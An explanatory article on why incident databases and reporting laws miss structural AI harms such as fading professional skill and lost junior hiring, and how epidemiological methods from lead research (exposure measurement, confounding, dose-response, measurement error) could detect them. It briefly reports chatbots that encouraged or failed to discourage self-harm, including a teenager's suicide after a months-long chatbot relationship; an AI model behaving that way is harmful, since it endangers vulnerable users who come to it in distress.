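# Detecting Structural AI Harms That Produce No Reportable Incident

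## Why some AI harms never appear in incident reports

Structural harm from artificial intelligence arises from how AI changes institutions, markets or shared conditions, and it is visible across populations rather than in single events. Employers might slowly stop hiring beginners, professionals who rely on software to judge cases might lose the ability to do so unaided, and control over important decisions might pass to fewer organizations. These changes can happen without any specific event in which something went wrong. An AI incident, by contrast, is a discrete event, with a time and usually an identifiable victim, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Examples include a car crash, a fraud with a cloned voice, and a court filing full of invented cases.

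Most organized monitoring of AI harm counts incidents, an approach borrowed from aviation. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) recounts that the founders of the best-known AI incident database wanted what airlines have, a shared record of failures that the whole industry can learn from. Public health researchers faced a different problem with leaded petrol, cigarettes and dirty air. No physician could point to the cigarette that caused a tumor, and a child who had lost a few IQ points to lead looked like any other child. Researchers established those harms by measuring people's exposure to the suspected cause, following them for years, and comparing places and periods. Incident records miss structural harms from AI that likewise can't be traced to a single event or recognized in a single person. Whether the public health methods can find them is an open question.

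### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that editors assemble from news stories, court filings and other open documents. Its slide deck for a US government workshop, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), lists the alternatives to "incident" that the database's founders rejected. They rejected "accidents" and "malfunctions" because those words leave out intended harm, and "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" because they were "not event-y".

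The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. It gives editors five questions: is there a specific event, can the editor identify an AI system, did that system help cause the harm, was there harm or a credible near miss beyond ordinary inconvenience, and does at least one source support the account? The causal question is a but-for test: if this specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system, the case is excluded. Hazards and general concerns go into a separate category, "issues". An earlier AI Incident Database page on that distinction gave the example of a news story on deepfakes and online relationships, which did not qualify as an incident because "We lack a specific example".

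The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, defines incidents more broadly. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI leads to harm, and its list of harms includes harm to communities and breaches of labor rights. A slow decline could well count as a "circumstance". But the monitor relies on news articles. A commercial service groups articles about the same event, language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and the system gathers further articles for up to four days. A ten-year decline doesn't produce news coverage concentrated in so short a period.

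The monitor does include some stories about patterns. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found trend pieces and composite narratives among its entries, which then numbered 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID. A structural harm reported this way counts as one entry, the same as a single fraud.

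Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition covers events that caused harm or could have. The OECD's scheme does not exclude a harm just because it lasts a long time. According to techUK's summary, the OECD's term "AI disaster" can cover widespread, long-lasting effects, but a disaster must first qualify as a serious incident.

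### What the law requires in December 2026

Reporting laws can compel disclosure of things no journalist sees, but they have not filled the gap because so far they cover less than the databases do.

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act create reporting duties. Article 55, which already applies, covers providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable and widely used ones. It requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They send these reports to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, and where appropriate to national authorities.

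Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty was due to start in August 2026 when the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, then amended the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. In practice, the Article 73 duty is delayed until those dates. An online guide to the change, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force, so Article 55 still applies. According to Orrick's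 *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office also gains exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and a role in receiving serious incident reports.

These dates matter little for structural harm because of what "serious" means. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the qualifying harms under the Commission's draft guidance: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Rights violations come closest to covering structural harm, since a biased screening tool may violate the rights of many applicants at once, but an employer who stops advertising junior posts violates nobody's rights.

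California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws bind only a handful of frontier developers, who must report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model. Neither law requires public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting in May 2026, although Wei and Heim count China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require companies to report illegal content to the government.

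One European duty comes closer to covering these harms. Article 72 of the AI Act and the accompanying code of practice require providers to collect and analyze data on their systems after release, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither text specifies how to analyze the data. Each provider also monitors only its own products, so a change across a whole labor market would not show up in any one company's logs.

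### What the editors concede

The people who run and study these databases acknowledge the gap. Atherton and McGregor presumptively exclude "aggregate claims that cannot be resolved into identifiable events", and they tell editors to file a bare statistical disparity as an issue until someone can trace the incidents behind it. This rule is sensible for an archive of events, but it fits poorly with the guide's definition of an issue as an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. A careful study showing that AI had removed one in twenty entry-level jobs would be filed as an issue, even though the harm had already occurred and been detected.

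The editors have changed their minds about how strict to be. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) asked how a reporting system should handle a harm spread across thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". They chose to index such cases, while admitting that these were perhaps the hardest entries to analyze or compare. The 2026 guide excludes such cases by default but allows exceptions.

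Leaving these harms out can also distort conclusions about the harms that are recorded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 incidents from the AIID and from AIAAIC, a similar repository that defines an incident as a "sudden" event. Most of the incidents harmed people who had never used the system at fault, such as the subjects of deepfakes. But the researchers warn that harms without a single precipitating event are unlikely to appear in either source. Several of these missing harms, including weaker critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation, may fall largely on users. So non-users may make up most of the recorded victims partly because the harms they suffer are more likely to make the news.

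This differs from ordinary underreporting, which is also a large problem. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the definition of an incident. If each filter let half the cases through, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Better laws and more diligent editors can let more cases through, but they cannot help when there was no event to report. Atherton and McGregor caution that a lack of records does not prove a lack of incidents. For structural harm the caution has to go further, because one would expect an empty record whether the harm is enormous or absent.

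### No onset, no victim, no single system

A harm can fail to produce an event in three ways, and the first is that it has no clear starting point. Editors of the AI Incident Database must date every record, using the date of the event if they can, otherwise the date of the first known harm, and failing that the date a source published the story. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was hard to date. Authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not tell when the faulty components entered the process, or when the harm to the families could be considered over. The case still got into the database because specific families had suffered and could testify to it. A skill that fades through disuse also has no clear start date, but nobody comes forward to testify about the loss.

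Often nobody can identify the victim. A graduate looking for work has no way of knowing about a vacancy that an employer decided not to open. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one well-known entry of roughly this kind, about a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues were unsure whether any individual viewer had been directly harmed. If there was a danger, it was to the political life that all the viewers shared.

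The last obstacle is the lack of a single responsible system. Harms are harder to report when many systems each contribute a little than when the culprit is simply unknown. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, drew the greatest demand for response and legislation. But suppose that 200 employers hire fewer junior staff after buying a dozen competing AI products. If any one product had not existed, its customers would have bought another, and hiring would have fallen by nearly as much. Under the but-for test, then, none of the twelve products caused the decline, although together they caused all of it.

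### Where structural harm begins and ends

That decline in hiring is a clear case of structural harm. It arises from a change in a market and is visible only when someone counts hires across many firms. No employer has dismissed anyone, and no AI system has malfunctioned.

A suicide linked to a chatbot is harder to classify. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, including the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had spent months in a close relationship with a persona on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. They coded the case twice, as loss of life and as damage to public health. They also observed that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single exchange crosses a safety threshold. The death is still an incident, because it has a date, a victim and a product.

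In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 850 million weekly users by that December, this comes to some 1.3 million people a week. The figure measures distress that people bring to the chatbot, and some of them may have left the conversation better off. This pattern would be a structural harm if chatbots had changed where people in crisis turn for help, and if that change had made self-harm in the population more common than it would otherwise have been. Neither a single death nor a count of database entries can establish these two conditions. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composite entries, one of them based on OpenAI's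 statement, accounted for nearly all of the increase.

Scale alone does not make a harm structural. In another incident from the same study of children, a weapons-detection system at a Baltimore-area school mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm in 2025, and armed police handcuffed the student. If the system raised a thousand such alarms in a thousand schools, each would still be a separate incident with its own date and victim. The harm would become structural if, for example, schools came to treat an alarm as sufficient grounds for an armed response and students everywhere lived under that rule.

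### A thousand cases that nobody can find

Even a thorough investigation may be unable to identify the victims of an AI harm. Suppose, for example, that 100,000 professionals start using an AI assistant every day, and 11% of them fail a yearly test of unaided skill, compared with the 10% who would have failed without the assistant.

That makes 11,000 failures where there would have been 10,000, so the assistant has caused 1,000 extra. Nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Each of the 11,000 people sat the same test and failed it, and for any one of them the chance that the assistant made the difference is

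1,000 ÷ 11,000 ≈ 9%.

Under the but-for test, a failure counts only if it probably would not have happened without the assistant. Each of the 11,000 failures had about a 91% chance of happening anyway, so an editor who applied the test perfectly would record none of them, even though 1,000 would not have happened without the assistant. No failure would qualify until the risk more than doubled, to above 20%, so as many as 10,000 extra failures could go unrecorded.

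The 9% figure assumes that the assistant prevents no failures. If it caused 1,500 failures and prevented 500, the net rise would still be 1,000, but the chance that it caused any given failure would be nearer 14%. Both figures are also averages, and some people will be more susceptible than others. Neither complication helps identify the people whose failures the assistant caused.

The total is easy to detect by comparing these professionals with 100,000 similar people who do not use the assistant. Chance alone would typically shift the gap between the two groups by about 140 cases, far less than the gap of 1,000.

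In such a comparison, *exposure* is contact with the suspected cause, described by its amount, duration and kind. Here it is daily work with the assistant. A person's own use of AI is *personal exposure*. People who have never used a chatbot can still have *ambient exposure*, for example by looking for work in a market that AI has changed. The *outcome* is the quantity measured to detect harm, here the share who fail. Whether a change in the outcome counts as harm is a separate judgment. For example, few people worried about lower scores on unaided arithmetic once calculators were common.

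The *counterfactual* is what the outcome would have been without the exposure, here the 10%. It can be stipulated in an invented example, but nobody can observe it in practice, because these 100,000 people did use the assistant. Researchers have to estimate it from other people or other years, and a *confounder* can mislead them. This is a third factor that affects both exposure and outcome, so the two can move together even if neither causes the other. Perhaps understaffed employers adopt the assistant first and also cut training. Their workers might have failed at a rate of 11% regardless, in which case the assistant caused none of the extra failures. A confounder can also hide harm. If the best-run employers adopt first, and their staff would have failed at only 9% without the assistant, the true excess is 2,000 failures.

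### A question that data could answer

The question "Is AI making professionals worse at their jobs?" is too vague to answer. Medical researchers make such questions specific with PICO, which stands for patient or problem, intervention, comparison and outcome. Mengesha and colleagues adapted it to AI incidents in a scheme that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which countable harmful event to look for, and over what period. A structural harm produces no event to count, so the question needs a measured outcome instead. The comparison must be explicit because it supplies the counterfactual. Since the concern is small effects on large populations, the question should also state the smallest effect worth finding.

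| Part | Weaker unaided judgment | Fewer junior hires |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Radiologists in their first five years of practice | People aged 22 to 25 seeking office work |
| Exposure | Reading most scans with AI help | Share of an occupation's tasks for which employers use AI |
| Outcome | Share who fail a test without AI | New hires per quarter |
| Comparison | Similar radiologists who read most scans alone | The same age group in occupations with little AI use |
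| Period | Three years from first use | Two years before adoption to three years after |
| Smallest effect worth finding | A rise of one percentage point | A fall of 3% |

The last row largely determines how many people the study needs. By the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 14,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 11%, but only about 680 to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. A study of 700 people per group that finds no difference therefore doesn't rule out a one-point rise, which would mean 1,000 additional failures among 100,000 people.

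## Measuring exposure: what blood lead showed and how to measure exposure to AI

Even a large enough study can miss a harm if researchers cannot tell who was exposed to the suspected cause and how heavily. Lead is the classic example. Physicians have recognized severe lead poisoning for centuries, but according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there was no convincing evidence until 1979 that fairly low doses reduced children's IQ. By then, leaded gasoline had been on sale in the United States for more than half a century.

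### Robert Kehoe and the demand for proof

Tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, went on sale in the United States in 1923. Workers in the plants that made it soon began to hallucinate, and 13 to 15 are known to have died (Needleman 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*). The manufacturers suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference. Everyone there agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, but they disagreed about the much smaller doses that the public would breathe from exhaust.

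Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents, told the conference that sales would end at once if anyone could show "an actual danger to the public". Until then, he argued, a product this valuable should not go "into the discard on the basis of opinion". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains that critics could not meet this demand because they had little evidence of their own, most of the data at the conference came from the industry or from studies it had sponsored, and chronic harm would take years to appear. One physician unsuccessfully proposed the opposite rule, that sales should wait until someone had shown the additive to be safe.

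A government committee reported in January 1926 that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline. It also warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character" and asked for the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for more research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry. Sales resumed that June. By the early 1970s, more than 270,000 tons of lead a year went into American gasoline.

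Kehoe spent the following decades measuring lead with industry funding. At a plant in Dayton, Ohio, he tested workers who did not handle the additive, found lead in their blood, and concluded that lead was a normal constituent of the body. Critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, so he traveled to a village in rural Mexico and found lead in the residents there too. The villagers, Needleman recounts, cooked and ate from pottery that contained lead. Both groups Kehoe had treated as unexposed had therefore been exposed.

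Clair Patterson, a geochemist, uncovered the error because stray lead kept spoiling his attempts to date the Earth. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents, where he measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-water tuna and mummies from before the Iron Age. He concluded that modern Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors, which meant that the levels Kehoe called normal were merely typical. Patterson also rejected Kehoe's view that a person either has lead poisoning or does not. He expected a *dose-response* relationship, in which the outcome changes with the amount of exposure, with subtle damage at doses far too low to produce symptoms.

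Nriagu blames Kehoe's rule for delaying controls on environmental lead for nearly four decades. But the Surgeon General opened the 1925 conference by noting that no federal statute let his service regulate such a product, so better evidence might not have stopped sales that year. The rule also left the measurement of exposure to the companies that sold the product, and their measurements made widespread contamination look natural.

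### Needleman's milk teeth

Needleman had worked at a community health center in North Philadelphia, where he met a likable teenager who struggled with words and ideas. According to the public health blog The Pump Handle, he wondered how many such children were missed cases of lead poisoning. To find out, he needed a record of exposure from years earlier, which a blood test could not provide. Lead has a half-life in blood of about 35 days, according to *Recent Developments in Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children* (Koller, Brown and colleagues, 2004). At that rate, an eighth of a single dose would remain in the blood after 105 days. A child who absorbed a lot of lead at two, when blood levels usually peak, might have an unremarkable blood test at seven.

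Bone stores lead for much longer than blood does, but nobody could justify taking bone samples from healthy children. Milk teeth also store lead, and children shed them anyway. Needleman published a pilot study in 1972 in which 69 teeth from inner-city Philadelphia clinics averaged 51.1 parts per million of lead, and 40 from suburban clinics averaged 11.1.

Needleman and his colleagues then recruited first and second graders in two Massachusetts towns, Chelsea and Somerville, and published the results as *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979). They analyzed teeth from 2,146 children, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning, and gave detailed tests to children at the two extremes, 58 with high lead and 100 with low lead. The high-lead children had significantly lower IQ scores and did worse on tests of attention and of processing speech. None of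 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers had also rated the classroom behavior of all 2,146 children, and they reported problems more often in children with more lead in their teeth.

Because the researchers tested the children only after the exposure, the lead could have been a result of the children's learning difficulties rather than a cause. Children who already had difficulties might have been more likely to chew on paint and swallow soil. *Neuropsychiatric implications of low level exposure to lead* reports that teachers' ratings were related to lead in the teeth but not to pica, the habit of eating such things. That makes reverse causation less likely, but to rule it out, researchers would have to measure lead from infancy onward.

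### Blood lead and gasoline

Because lead stays in blood for only a short time, blood tests were unsuitable for Needleman but ideal for tracking current exposure. Between 1976 and 1980, the second US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey covered 27,801 people, and the Centers for Disease Control analyzed blood from 9,933 of them. In 1983, Joseph Annest and his colleagues reported that average blood lead had fallen by about 37% in four years. According to the newsletter LEAD Action News, this fall closely followed the decline in the amount of lead that refiners added to gasoline.

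Two trends can fall together by coincidence, and a laboratory can produce a false trend if its instruments or methods drift. Annest's group checked for drift with quality-control samples and found that it could not explain the fall. Evidence from Turin, Italy, relied on chemistry rather than timing. Lead from different mines has different proportions of isotopes, and after 1979 the isotope ratio typical of lead from Broken Hill, Australia, fell by 30% in Turin's residents. This suggested that gasoline had supplied a similar share of the lead in their bodies.

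Blood lead continued to decline. According to the CDC, the mean level in Americans aged 1 to 74 fell by 78% between 1978 and 1991, at a fairly constant rate across age groups, races, income levels, and urban and rural areas. Researchers could tell from these surveys where much of the lead came from, but not whether it had damaged anyone's intelligence.

### Seven cohorts and 1,333 children

For that, researchers needed *cohort studies*, which record exposure in a group of people and follow them to see who develops the outcome. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven cohort studies, in Boston, Cincinnati, Cleveland, Rochester, Mexico City, Yugoslavia and Port Pirie in Australia. The original teams had followed the children from birth or infancy, tested their blood repeatedly,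 and measured their IQ between the ages of about five and ten.

The main confounders were the child's home and parents. Poorer children often live in older, more contaminated housing, and poverty can lower test scores in other ways. Lanphear and colleagues adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, the study site, and an inventory of how much stimulation and support the child received at home. Adjusting for six more variables, including prenatal exposure to tobacco and alcohol, made almost no difference.

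Their model estimated that IQ fell by 2.70 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of blood lead. Each doubling of blood lead therefore cost 2.70 × ln 2 ≈ 1.9 points, whether from 5 to 10 micrograms per deciliter (µg/dL) or from 15 to 30. Equal additions of lead do more harm when the starting level is low:

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | Estimated IQ loss (points) | Loss per µg/dL |
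|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

The official level of concern at the time was 10 µg/dL, so more than half of the estimated loss between 2.4 and 30 µg/dL occurred at levels that authorities did not treat as elevated.

This curve had consequences for policy. Rothenberg and Rothenberg (2005) found in *Testing the Dose–Response Specification in Epidemiology* that the logarithmic curve fitted data from the same children significantly better than a straight line. They then estimated how much the fall in American blood lead, from 17.1 µg/dL in 1976 to 2.0 in 1999, added to the lifetime earnings of one year's cohort of children. The estimate was $149 billion using the straight line and $319 billion using the curve.

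Some critics suspected that the curved relationship between blood lead and IQ was a statistical artifact, because blood lead has a long tail of high values and IQ does not. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead* reports, however, that separate straight lines fitted to low and high ranges of exposure also showed a steeper slope in the low range. Lanphear and colleagues estimated a loss of 2.94 IQ points per µg/dL among the 103 children whose measured blood lead never reached 7.5 µg/dL, compared with 0.16 among the rest.

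### Ernhart's objections

Claire Ernhart had contributed the Cleveland data and helped to plan the analysis, but she withdrew as an author because she disagreed with the conclusions. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, argued that the researchers had not fully removed the influence of home and parents, because both are hard to measure. She also objected to their choice of exposure measure. They had four measures: blood lead at the time of the IQ test, peak blood lead, the lifetime average, and the early childhood average. They emphasized the first, which had the strongest association with IQ. In the groups with the least lead, Ernhart wrote, the other three showed no significant association. Also, 67% of the crucial 103 children came from a single city, Rochester.

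In their reply, *Lead and IQ in Children*, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) explained that all the investigators, including Ernhart, had agreed beforehand to use whichever measure best predicted IQ. Adjusting for every available confounder changed the slope among the 103 children only from −2.94 to −2.99. The slope for lifetime average lead was similar, at −3.13, but narrowly missed statistical significance. They also reported that leaving out Rochester changed the overall result by less than 3%.

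That last answer concerns all 1,333 children, so it does not settle the question for very low doses. Without Rochester, only about 34 of the 103 children would be left, too few to support a conclusion about such doses. A later correction also weakened the defense of the exposure measure. In *Erratum* (2019), Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues disclosed that they had used the wrong IQ score for the Boston children and had set some of those children's blood lead values 2 µg/dL too high. In the corrected data, early-childhood blood lead fitted the IQ scores very slightly better than blood lead at the time of the test. They kept the original measure because its estimate was more precise. The US Environmental Protection Agency and other investigators concluded that the errors had only minor effects and did not change the scientific conclusions.

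The evidence for harm across the whole range of exposure was therefore strong, but the exact slope at the lowest doses was less certain. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead* describes later evidence from a separate group of 261 children whose blood lead averaged only 1.7 µg/dL. Those with more lead in their blood still tended to have lower IQs.

### What five points do to a population

Some skeptics accepted the numbers but doubted that they mattered. Koller and colleagues cite the psychologist Alan Kaufman, who argued that losing a few IQ points was unlikely to have meaningful consequences for society. They also note that lead explained only 1 to 4% of the variation in children's cognitive ability, while social and parenting factors explained 40% or more.

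But a loss too small to notice in one child still changes how many people in a population fall below any fixed line. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean, and about 2.3% of people score lower. If the mean drops to 95, then 70 is only

(95 − 70) ÷ 15 ≈ 1.67

standard deviations below it, and the share scoring lower rises to 4.8%. Among 100,000 children, that is an increase from about 2,300 to about 4,800. At the other end, the number scoring above 130 falls from about 2,300 to about 1,000. A shift of this size is realistic: by the pooled estimate, the fall in American blood lead between 1976 and 1999 was worth 2.70 × ln(17.1 ÷ 2.0) ≈ 5.8 points.

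The calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount. If half the children lost ten points and the others none, the mean would still fall by five, but more children would score below 70 (5.7%).

A harm can be large even when exposure explains little of the variation in outcomes. Suppose that half the children in a city are exposed to lead and lose five IQ points each. Exposure then accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the city's scores, because children differ for many other reasons. Yet the exposed children are twice as likely as unexposed children to score below 70. The same arithmetic would apply if AI caused a slight, widespread loss of professional skill.

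### What a blood test for AI would have to measure

A blood test measures the combined lead a person has absorbed from paint, exhaust and food. It doesn't rely on anyone's memory or on a manufacturer's cooperation, and its results can be compared across cities and years. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI, partly because exposure to AI isn't a single quantity.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air pollution research. The ambient level of a pollutant is its concentration in the shared air, while personal exposure is what each person breathes in. With AI, asking a chatbot for medical advice is personal exposure. Ambient exposure comes from algorithms such as those that rank search results, score credit applications and decide who waits longest in an emergency department.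 A single model update can change the exposure of millions of people, wherever they live.

The two overlap. People choose to scroll through a news feed whose contents an algorithm selects. One person's use also becomes part of other people's surroundings when it changes what an algorithm shows them, or when colleagues read that person's AI-written reports.

Ambient exposure makes it hard to find an unexposed comparison group, a problem Kehoe had in Dayton. Suppose using AI lowers a person's score on an unaided test by one point, and AI-driven changes in schools and workplaces lower everyone's score by three. Users would lose four points and non-users three, so comparing the two groups would show a loss of one point and miss the three that everyone lost. Detecting those three points would require a comparison with people or periods that had less ambient exposure.

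Personal exposure also has several dimensions. Parikh and colleagues list whether a person has access to AI, which tools they use, how intensively and for what purpose they use them, and how dependent they are on them. They analyze a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among those without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Use for health varied by race and ethnicity, with 30% of Black adults, 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults reporting it, though some of these groups were small. A single yes-or-no question about AI use is inadequate because it would group together people whose habits have little in common.

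### The available measures and what they miss

Researchers currently have five main kinds of measure.

| Measure | Unit | Personal exposure | Ambient exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population survey | Person | Yes, from memory | Only what people notice |
| Device or company usage log | Device or account | Yes, with exact times | No |
| Task-based occupational score | Occupation | Potential use only | Potential change in a job market |
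| Observed-use score | Task or occupation | Group average only | Partly, within an occupation |
| Firm adoption survey | Firm | No | Yes, for staff and applicants |

**Surveys** are the only one of these methods that can readily cover users and non-users in their true proportions. Researchers can also use them to ask about purpose and dependence, which logs may not show. But people judge their own digital habits poorly, as earlier research on time spent on Facebook showed. Many also don't recognize AI built into a search engine or an email program, and job applicants can't report that software rejected their résumés if the employer never told them.

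**Usage logs** do not depend on memory. A company's logs can show when people used its product, for how long and for what. But they leave out non-users and any use of a competitor's product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on platform data to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Counting accounts can also misstate the number of users, because one person may have several accounts or a whole office may share one. A log on the user's own device can cover several products, although it may record only that an app was open. Companies also control the records needed to study their own products, much as the lead industry once did, and researchers generally see only what the companies choose to share.

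**Task-based scores** estimate where AI could be useful. The best known are from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). People and a language model rated the tasks in a US government database of occupations, judging whether access to a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. Some tasks qualified with the model alone, and others only with additional software built on it. A job's score can depend heavily on how much the second group counts. In a job with 20 equally important tasks, six might qualify with the model alone, eight only with extra software, and six not at all. The job would score 0.30 if the software-dependent tasks counted for nothing, 0.50 if they counted half, and 0.70 if they counted in full.

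These scores cover the whole economy, and economists have used them widely to study hiring. But they estimate how much workers could use AI, not how much they actually do. Two paralegals get the same score even if one drafts everything with AI and the other has never tried it. The comparable measure for lead would be the age of a child's house. Older houses are more likely to have lead paint, but some of their occupants absorb none. The scores also reflect what raters believed in 2023 about models that are now far out of date.

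**Observed-use scores** are based on how people use AI. For the Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI company Anthropic began publishing in 2025, a language model sorts samples of conversations with the company's Claude models by the occupational task they most resemble. The index also separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with the model. It can detect uses that task raters did not expect, and changes in use from one edition to the next. It cannot show how many workers are involved, since a thousand conversations about contract law might come from a thousand lawyers, from ten, or from students doing homework. Because the index covers only one company's products, customers moving to a competitor could look like a decline in use.

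**Firm adoption surveys** are closer to the decisions that shape a job market. The US Census Bureau, for example, has asked businesses every two weeks whether they recently used AI in producing goods or services. The survey misses employees who use AI through a private account without telling anyone, and a firm with one trial subscription gives the same "yes" as a firm that has automated its customer service. The adoption rate also depends on whether firms are weighted by how many people they employ. If one firm in ten uses AI but those firms employ half the workforce, the rate is 10% unweighted and 50% weighted.

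The choice among these measures depends on the harm. To study fading skills, researchers need to know how much of a person's work AI does, which calls for device logs and a survey of the same people. To study missing junior jobs, they have to measure what employers do, because graduates who never get an interview may not use AI at all. A firm survey combined with occupational scores is more useful here than any record of the graduates' own AI use. Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the outcomes. Lanphear and colleagues had a rule for choosing theirs and still faced years of argument over it.

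### When the same exposure is no longer the same

Lead did not change between 1976 and 1980, so Annest's group only had to check that the laboratory had not changed either. With AI, the technology and the instruments used to measure exposure to it both change. Parikh and colleagues call the exposure "non-stationary" because companies update models between measurements, sometimes without users noticing. A chatbot also adapts to each user, so two people who use the same version for the same amount of time may have quite different experiences.

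An analyst might use an AI assistant for an hour a day in both 2023 and 2026, but have it write 20% of her reports in 2023 and 80% in 2026. If her unaided skill declines in proportion to the share of reports she no longer writes, a researcher who records hours will see constant exposure and growing harm, and may conclude that something other than AI is responsible. If the researcher does attribute the harm to AI, the effect of each hour will seem to have quadrupled. Hours are even less informative for agents, which carry out long tasks after a single instruction, because a user may spend two minutes delegating a day's work.

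The share of work that a person delegates is a more stable measure than hours or messages. Researchers can also record the product, model version and date, so they can later separate people who used different generations of the technology. When a survey question or scoring method has to change, they can run the old and new versions side by side for a time to see how much of any jump comes from the change in method. These steps don't make results from an old model apply to a new one, and Parikh and colleagues point out that the most rigorous studies of AI's effects used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

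### How random error hides an effect

Even with a stable definition, every measurement of exposure includes some error. Random errors make the effect of exposure look smaller than it is, even in a large sample.

Suppose that each extra hour of daily AI use lowers a score on an unaided test by two points. People's true use varies with a variance of 1, in squared hours. They report it imperfectly, and the errors, which are unrelated to their true use or their scores, also have a variance of 1. The *reliability* of the reports is the share of their variance that reflects real differences:

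reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5.

People who report two hours more than average have, typically, used AI for only one hour more than average. The rest is error. Their scores are therefore two points lower, not four, and a researcher who divides two points by two reported hours will estimate a loss of one point per hour. In general,

estimated slope = true slope × reliability.

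Measurement error also makes the effect harder to distinguish from chance. The correlation between exposure and outcome is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so the sample needed to detect a small correlation grows in proportion to 1 ÷ reliability. With a true correlation of 0.10, a study needs about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. At a reliability of 0.5, the correlation drops to about 0.07 and the study needs about 1,570 people. Doubling the sample restores the chance of detecting an effect, but the estimated slope is still half the true one.

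Researchers can correct the estimated slope by dividing it by the survey's reliability, which they can estimate by asking the same people twice. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the correlation between the answers equals the reliability, and averaging the answers raises a reliability of 0.5 to about 0.67. But people who misjudge their use in the same way both times will make the survey look more reliable than it is. Comparing their answers with device logs is a better check, and Parikh and colleagues recommend smartphone data for this purpose.

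If a researcher instead assigns every paralegal the true average AI use among paralegals, individuals will differ from that figure in both directions, but this scatter makes the estimated slope of a straight line less precise without shrinking it. The slope does shrink if the averages themselves contain random errors, as they might if raters misjudged what a language model could do for each job.

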